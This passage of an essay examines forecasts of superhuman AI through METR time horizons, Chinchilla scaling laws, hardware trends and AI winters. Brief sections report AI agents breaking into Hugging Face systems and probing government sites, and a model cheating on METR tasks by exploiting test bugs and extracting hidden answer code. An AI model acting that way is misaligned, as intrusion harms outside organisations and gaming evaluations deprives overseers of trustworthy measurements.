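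The last tasks that AI masters may be ones that people find easy. Mitchell describes Moravec's paradox, that machines can do well at intelligence tests or draughts while lacking the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* that a mathematician used the AI system Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, and LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Even if the proof is sound, it does not show that AI can do tasks most people find easier, such as driving.

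LeCun dislikes talk of general intelligence for a different reason. According to Hindustan Times, he considers people extremely specialised and thinks they seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they do not understand. This matters less for the argument here, because superhuman general capability requires machines to cover the tasks that people do, not every possible task. But any fixed list of tasks would leave out those that nobody has thought of yet. Tests with unfamiliar problems, such as ARC-AGI-3, are useful partly because they check whether machines can cope with such tasks.

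### Where a ceiling would matter

Walsh argues that intelligence may run into limits. Some are physical, such as the speed of light. Others may emerge from complexity. Dunbar's number, for example, relates brain size to group size in primates and implies that people can maintain only about 100 to 250 stable relationships. Computation also has limits. Exponentially faster machines would still be too slow to run some algorithms, and greater speed would not make undecidable problems decidable.

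These were arguments against a runaway explosion of intelligence. Walsh still expected AI to become superhuman, and in 2016 he thought this would take 30 or 40 years. He thought we might have to program much of the improvement "painfully ourselves". *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) also distinguishes superhuman AI from a runaway explosion before disputing Walsh's arguments. Walsh, though a critic of the singularity, therefore agrees with Harris that superhuman AI does not need runaway exponential growth.

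A ceiling on AI progress defeats Harris's conclusion only if it is at or below the human level. Suppose the best people score 100 on some task, machines now score 50, and machines close a tenth of the remaining gap to their ceiling each year. If the ceiling is 200, they overtake people in about four years. If it is 110, they take about 17 years, and if it is 101, about 37. If it is 100 or lower, they never overtake people. A ceiling above the human level can therefore only delay superhuman capability and limit how far machines surpass people.

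Nobody knows where the ceiling on intelligence is. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to it, but equally little reason to think that the ceiling is far above the human level. He also argued that this level is probably not a tipping point for an intelligence explosion, because Copernicus and Darwin taught people not to regard themselves as special. By the same reasoning, it would be a strange coincidence if the limit of all possible intelligence lay exactly there. Machines have also passed the best people in Go and some other fields, so there is at least no general barrier at the human level. The limits on computation give no reason to place the ceiling below people, because people cannot solve undecidable problems either.

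The management scholar Gautam Mukunda raises a different limit, on what intelligence can achieve. In a 2026 column reprinted by News India Times, he argues that intelligence needs feedback. AI has done best in areas such as mathematics and programming, where feedback is fast and answers are clearly right or wrong. Curing cancer requires experiments on living systems that take years to respond, and a more intelligent researcher cannot speed them up. He also notes that the Los Alamos laboratory, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

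Slow experiments slow people down too, so they do not prevent machines from becoming better than people at choosing and interpreting experiments. They may be a greater obstacle to training machines, which learn partly from feedback. If a machine needs thousands of results to become good at a task, and each result takes years, that task could be among the last where machines overtake people.

### Whether development could stop

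Harris thought only a catastrophe would stop progress for good, and said there was "no brake to pull". But AI development has slowed sharply before, in periods that researchers call AI winters.

Mitchell describes two AI winters, periods when interest and funding fell. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Then in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little the neural networks of the day could do. Britain and the United States both cut funding sharply after official reports took a very negative view of AI's prospects. Interest returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, and with large government projects in Japan and the United States. Expert systems failed in situations their rules did not cover, and by the end of the decade a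 new winter had begun. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

Both winters delayed AI progress but did not end it. Some research continued under other names, such as machine learning, and neural networks returned around 2010. Mitchell attributes their return to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Other industries kept paying for better chips throughout both winters, so AI researchers came back to far more powerful hardware than they had left. The winters therefore support Harris less than they first appear to, because they show only that AI can recover from a loss of money and confidence while Moore's law continues. If chips had stopped improving too, AI might have recovered more slowly or not at all.

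Developers paused training in 2026 for a different reason: they were worried about what their systems could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of its training in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

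The August pauses were short delays. The September pause had no fixed end, but OpenAI named a condition for resuming, so it too was meant as a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but he too asked for slower progress, not an end to it. According to the ANI news report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

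Companies can evidently hold back their own training, so Harris's remark is too strong as stated. Stopping the whole field is harder, because a company that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. The rivals would also have to agree that there is a danger. LeCun does not, and Alliancy reports that he sees calls to restrict open-source AI as partly an attempt to capture the market. A permanent stop would require companies and governments to honor an agreement to stop for generations, even as leaders change and the machines become cheaper to build.

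## Forecasts that extend past trends

Harris's argument gives no date, and it would survive any slowdown that still let improvements add up to the gap. A forecast based on a trend is more exposed. The forecaster picks a quantity with a measured history, decides what value of it would be enough, and calculates when growth at the past rate will reach that value. If the quantity stands at y₀, doubles every D months and has to reach K, the wait in months is

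T = D × log₂(K ÷ y₀).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come. Underestimating K by a factor of two therefore leaves out only one doubling. An error in D, the doubling time, matters more because it affects every doubling. If doublings take twice as long as expected, so does the whole wait. The forecast fails if growth stops being exponential. Linear growth, for example, would take far longer to cover a gap of many doublings.

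### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated how much computing power would match a brain and when people could buy it for $1,000. He began with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He then extrapolated the number of MIPS that $1,000 buys, which had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that rate, hardware fit for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

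The hardware part of the forecast has been fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $900 in 1998 prices, performs roughly 83 trillion floating-point operations a second. Moravec's threshold was 100 trillion instructions a second. Operations and instructions are different units, but the figures are close for a forecast made 24 years earlier.

However, nobody runs a humanlike robot on such a card. Moravec assumed that nobody would dedicate a $20 million computer to imitating one person, so AI research would have to wait for cheap machines. Developers instead spend billions of dollars on chips because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of people. Moravec partly foresaw this, since he expected large computers "at the factory" to do the training and companies to copy the results into many robots, but his threshold covered only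 the cost of running a mind.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extended the trend in much the same quantity, calculations per second for $1,000, and expected its growth to speed up. In his data on 49 machines, the quantity doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and calculated that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

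Kurzweil did not rely on Moore's law, which he expected to end by 2019. He thought that each computing technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a levelling off, and that a new technology takes over when the old one runs out. By his count this had already happened four times. He also offered a model of the acceleration. Let W be people's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power per dollar is proportional to W, and knowledge grows in proportion to the computing that people do. If spending on computing also grows exponentially at a rate n, then

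dW/dt = k eⁿᵗ W,

so the growth rate of W itself rises exponentially. The weak point is the constant k. It implies that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. Bloom's finding that chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep density doubling suggests that new knowledge gets harder to find.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too high. The RTX 4090 falls short of 2 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of about 240, though it runs faster at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Kurzweil thought that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years, and if price-performance doubled every year, this shortfall would delay them by only about eight years. But growth has also been slower than he forecast. His formula implies that price-performance more than doubles every year by 2023, while Epoch AI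 estimates that it has grown by about 49% a year since then. At that rate, closing the shortfall would take about 14 years.

Kurzweil called hardware a "necessary but not sufficient" condition. He found scanning the brain and copying its design the most compelling route to the software. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly given 2029 as the year when an AI will be able to do everything a person can, and 2045 for the singularity. Today's language models did not come from brain scans, so if AI does reach human level by 2029, Kurzweil's date will have been right even though part of his reasoning was wrong.

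In a 2020 draft report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, set her threshold at the compute needed to train transformative AI, rather than to run a brain. She defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She projected the compute of the largest training run a developer could afford, which depends on spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency. Nobody knew how much compute transformative AI would take, so she spread her estimate over several biological comparisons, from the computation in a brain as a child grows up, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

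Those two anchors are 56 doublings apart, so her forecast depended as much on the threshold as on the growth rate. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Neither date has arrived, but one of her assumptions already looks too cautious. She expected better methods to halve the compute needed every two to three years, whereas Genewein and colleagues use a threefold gain every year.

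### How METR measures the time horizon

Forecasters can avoid guessing how much computing intelligence needs if they extend a measure of capability instead. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR explains the method in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

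p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks can differ widely. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

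In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar because the main weakness of these systems is unreliability. If β is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success on four-hour tasks, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which has grown at a similar rate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly but has not measured them, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

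### How fast capability has grown

According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had one of about 50 minutes. This is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 for those released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so growth sped up on both sets, but by different amounts. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a quarter, so the 89-day figure is probably a little too short. Later estimates are closer to four months. Anthropic gave roughly that figure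 in *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute found 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

METR fitted exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves to data from models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It did not use an S-curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown, and because small changes in early data can hugely change an S-curve's estimated ceiling. This is sensible, but the exponential's good fit cannot rule out a ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

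The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar change of pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year, so the best public models have kept to the faster pace without clearly speeding up again. However, Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025.

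At a rate of 15 index points and three time-horizon doublings a year, each doubling corresponds to about five points, so the two measures describe much the same progress.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but few tasks in its suite are still too hard for the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

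Human completion times are also less certain for long tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes people on social media taking the result as a sign that AI was taking off. The result suggests that the model was better than its predecessors, but METR could not tell how much better.

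Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five selected tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

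### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach one month. The table below starts from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026 and shows when it would reach one working month at different rates of progress.

| Assumed growth of the time horizon | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days | About 10 months | Early 2027 |
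| Doubling every 4 months | 13 to 14 months | May 2027 |
| Doubling every 207 days, close to the average since 2019 | 23 months | March 2028 |
| 16 more hours every year | Over 9 years | 2035 |

Every row ends at the same horizon, so any of them would satisfy Harris's argument, but a company deciding whether to train new programmers would want to know which one applies. The gap between rows widens for more distant targets. Going from a working month to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes about another 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and another 115 years if it grows by a fixed 16 hours a year.

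In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. The faster growth since 2024 would bring that date forward by about three years.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been estimated at about 12 hours. She raised her guess to over 100 hours in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

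Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would keep its meaning for such long tasks. People can rarely divide a one-hour task, such as fixing one bug, among several workers, but they can divide a month-long project and nearly always divide one that takes years. If AI agents can handle the pieces and coordinate among themselves, a model that manages two-week tasks might soon manage projects of almost any length. Its time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially, though the underlying ability might have improved only a little. She thought dividing projects this way would probably not work fully, because someone still has to understand the whole project.

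A narrower forecast was also too low. Researchers who had measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning predicted in 2026 that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, probably had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

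### Whether the trend carries over to real work

Even an accurate forecast of the time horizon would not be a forecast of superhuman general capability, because METR's tasks come mostly from software and related fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Second Thoughts points out that Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9.

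METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the analysis to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every domain improved at the same rate, a domain with a horizon 1,000 times shorter would lag by ten doublings, or a little over three years if each doubling takes four months. Second Thoughts doubts that the rates are the same and compares them to manufacturing costs, which fall much faster for some products than for others.

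Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. The second objection casts more doubt on METR's estimates for individual models than on the trend. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, each model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change and every forecast date would move later by one doubling time. The trend would be wrong if the percentage error grew with task length, which is possible because METR has measured human times for so few long tasks.

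OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a more direct test because it reports how often the company's agents completed real internal research tasks without help. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed at more than half of the tasks in each group, although METR had estimated in May that a model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

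One can fit METR's curve to these four numbers by placing the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is fairly close to the pace on METR's own tasks. The 80% horizon rises much less, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, particularly at 80%, where the curve extends well below the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have given their agents harder tasks as the models improved.

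In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. If he is right, people who need reliable results will wait much longer than METR's graph suggests. But his evidence covers only a few months, which is a weak basis for a forecast in either direction.

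### The dates forecasters gave in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 range from the next year or two to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project is near the early end. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, uses the time horizon as a central measure, and the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Naam says that both the scenario and the later updates project a singularity fairly soon. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would carry out all AI research without people by the end of 2026, and thought this much more likely within three to five years.

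In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The tests for the second are harder and include some for robots.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

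Some of this spread comes from the definitions, but forecasters also disagree about how much to trust the trend. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam's evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, so the experts may have underestimated progress on benchmarks but still be right that AGI is a long way off.

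### What would prove each kind of reasoning wrong

A trend forecast fails if the quantity is still below the threshold on the forecast date, or if it reaches the threshold much too early. Cotra's forecast looked likely to fail within two months because it assumed growth that was too slow, and Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed because it assumed growth that was too fast. Such failures show forecasters which assumption to change, but only while the measure still works. METR's current tasks cannot distinguish a horizon of 30 hours from one of 100, so they could not settle whether Cotra's revised guess is right.

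Harris's argument would be refuted only if AI progress stopped permanently or reached a limit below the abilities of the best people. A missed forecast date would not establish either, and both are hard to establish while AI is still improving.

Harris's argument can help a government decide whether to prepare for superhuman machines at all, provided it accepts his premises. But it needs a forecast of the rate of progress to decide whether to have rules in place by 2028 or by 2040, and it has to revise that forecast as new measurements come in. If no model can do a month's work by the end of 2028, the forecasts in the first three rows of the table will all have been wrong, and forecasters will need to explain what slowed down.

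## What scaling experiments show about more computing

To explain a slowdown, forecasters need to know how much capability improves with more compute. They can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods by looking at past trends, but they can with scaling experiments, in which researchers vary the compute and keep the method fixed.

### How a scaling experiment works

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers use its loss to measure how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct token a probability q, the loss on that token is −ln q, and the model's overall loss is the average across all the tokens in a large body of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

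Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models. They varied the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) from 70 million to 16 billion, and the amount of text from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they trained models of different sizes on each of nine compute budgets. A smaller model can be trained on more text for the same budget, and the lowest loss came at a size between the smallest and the largest.

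They also fitted a formula to the results, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

- L is the predicted loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A/Nᵅ is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/Dᵝ is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

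The constants A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. The last two terms add up to the reducible error, the part that more computing can remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so compute grows in proportion to both model size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their curves implied that Gopher was too large for its amount of training text. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. This matched their prediction, although they could run only one such comparison at that scale.

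### What it costs to halve the error

Halving the size term A/Nᵅ takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 7.7 times the parameters and 11.9 times the data. Halving both terms therefore takes about 90 times the compute, the product of the two increases.

The published exponents were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that rounding had distorted the published constants and that the original fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With the new exponents, halving the error takes about 50 times the compute. Shifting both exponents by one standard error (0.02) in the same direction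 changes this to about 40 or 60 times.

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same formula to their own training runs and to a public set called Farseer. The table shows how much more computing it would take to halve the reducible error under each fit.

| Fit | α | β | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 7.7 times | 11.9 times | 91 times |
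| Besiroglu and colleagues, part of the same data | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.3 times | 6.7 times | 49 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 7.7 times | 9.4 times | 72 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 13 times | 18 times | 234 times |

In every row, each further halving of the reducible error requires multiplying compute by the same factor. On the re-estimated figures, 49 times the compute halves the reducible error, about 2,400 times cuts it to a quarter, and about 116,000 times cuts it to an eighth. If the curve held that far, the 10,000-fold increase in the earlier example would remove about 80% of the reducible error.

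The gains look small when measured in loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the re-estimated formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible part lowers the loss to 1.90 and raises the typical probability of the correct token from 13.9% to 15.0%. A perfect model would reach only 16.2%.

The cost of a halving also depends on where researchers place the floor E. Videau and colleagues found that size and data interact, which the Chinchilla formula does not allow for, and they added one more exponent, k:

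L = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵏ

Videau and colleagues held back their largest runs to test this formula. Its predictions were off by 0.7% on average, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula. On the Farseer runs, however, the new formula lowers E, the constant floor on the loss, from 0.45 to 0.03. Nearly all the loss then counts as reducible, and halving it would take about 15,000 times the compute. Videau and colleagues warn that their runs are too small to distinguish a constant floor from a term that falls very slowly.

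Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law that predicted the loss of five new models to within 1%, though they used up to 113 times the compute of any run used to fit the law. For language models, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws built from small models unreliable. These results cast more doubt on exactly how much compute a halving takes than on the general pattern, which all these fits share.

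### Two meanings of "keep going"

Harris said that people do not need exponential progress, then added, "We just need to keep going." Under a scaling law, this has two very different meanings.

Developers could keep running the same computers. A cluster that supplies one unit of compute a year takes 49 years to supply 49 units. If one unit trains today's model, the first halving of the reducible error takes about half a century, and the second takes another 2,300 years. If developers instead keep increasing training compute fivefold every year, as they have since 2020, each halving takes about 2.4 years. If compute doubled every two years, at the pace of Moore's law, each halving would take about 11 years.

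Steady progress, measured in halvings, therefore depends on exponential growth in compute. If the loss required for superhuman capability is above the floor, Harris's conclusion would still hold for the cluster that never grows, but the second halving would not happen within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

All these figures assume a fixed method, and better methods could shorten every one of these waits.

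### The record in chess, Go and weather forecasting

Systems other than language models also show such returns. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of performance and computing power in five fields, some dating back to the 1950s, and fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power for each field.

| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power explains |
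|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three to seven days ahead | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory oil drilling | Success rate 43 percentage points higher, after allowing for wells getting harder to find | 85% |

In all five cases, performance improved linearly while computing power grew exponentially. Chess programs, for instance, used about 38% more computing power and gained about 38 Elo points each year.

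Chess also shows why the returns diminish. Each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it has to check. If each player had ten options at every turn, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead would mean checking a million. Weather models have a similar problem, because doubling their resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

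The evidence is strongest for chess and weather. The protein result rests on five data points, because almost none of about 200 papers reported their computing power, and the oil result rests on one company. All of these results also come from historical records, in which methods improved along with computers. Thompson and colleagues argue that more computing caused the gains, because engineers in these fields had tested its effect directly and paid heavily for bigger machines. But they also cite a finding that a modern chess program could match Garry Kasparov on a 1994 personal computer. Better programs therefore mattered more than one would guess from the 12% of variation left for other factors.

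Whether the trend looks linear also depends on the unit of performance. Ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points. A program with that lead scores about 80% against its opponent, so the increase multiplies its odds by about four. Measured in odds, performance follows a power law in computing power instead of growing with its logarithm. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws directly to their measures, and these described the data about as well as the straight lines did.

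Chess programs surpassed the best human players despite diminishing returns from more computing. In 2021, the best program's rating was 665 points above the highest any human had ever achieved. Reaching that level was expensive, but chips became cheaper and budgets grew enough to pay for it.

### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI scaling looks impressive over time but poor relative to the resources it uses. He starts from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of only 0.05. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 therefore took about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord notes that computer scientists would usually call a problem intractable if its compute requirements grew this fast.

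His figure is much larger than 50 or 90 because it refers to the whole loss, including the floor, which is the part that no model can remove. The 2020 formula has no floor, but under the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, the floor makes up 1.82 of Chinchilla's total loss of 1.97, so no amount of compute could halve that total. The smaller figure refers only to the loss above the floor, which makes it the better guide to what developers can still gain.

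Ord also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times the compute of GPT-3. The Chinchilla figures imply that each increase roughly halves the reducible error. He grants that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but says that they leave the shape of the curve unchanged. That is correct for a single improvement, but improvements that continue every year amount to exponential growth in effective compute.

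Ord suggests a way to resolve the paradox. Early supporters of scaling saw that companies could still increase their spending thousands of times, and that the benefits might justify it. Financial returns might also grow much faster than measures of quality. But spending can only increase so far. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had halved the error once with a million times the compute, and that by a third halving it would probably be "game over". He added in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that steady gains were coming from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot continue forever.

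### Small drops in error and large gains in use

Critics of this argument reply that loss is the wrong measure of value. For example, by the re-estimated formula, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla should differ by only about 1.3%. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher correctly answered 60.0% of a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Chinchilla answered 67.6%, which is about a fifth fewer wrong answers. However, Chinchilla was also trained on more than four times as much text, which probably helped it answer factual questions.

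Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make the general case with tasks that have many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete with a success rate s is

H = ln s ÷ ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy, the task can be 138 steps long, and at 99.9% it can be 693. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can complete. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy get smaller near 100%.

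Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All except the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. Tests of single steps would have missed most of this difference.

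The experiments also showed that the formula is too simple. Models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and this happened in larger models too. Letting models reason before answering removed the effect. Real models can also correct their errors, which would make the formula too pessimistic.

This reply weakens Ord's claim that scaling improves models too little for the compute it uses, but compute still has to grow exponentially. If errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible error, which nobody has established, doubling the length of tasks a model can complete would take about 49 times the compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, task length would double every 29 months, or every 17 months if methods also became three times as efficient each year. METR's time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently.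 Either errors on real tasks fall much faster than loss does, or much of the recent progress came from something the Chinchilla formula doesn't include.

### Reinforcement learning

One candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, a program scores its answers, and training makes successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on measuring how it scales. For a fixed model and fixed training problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-curve:

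R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

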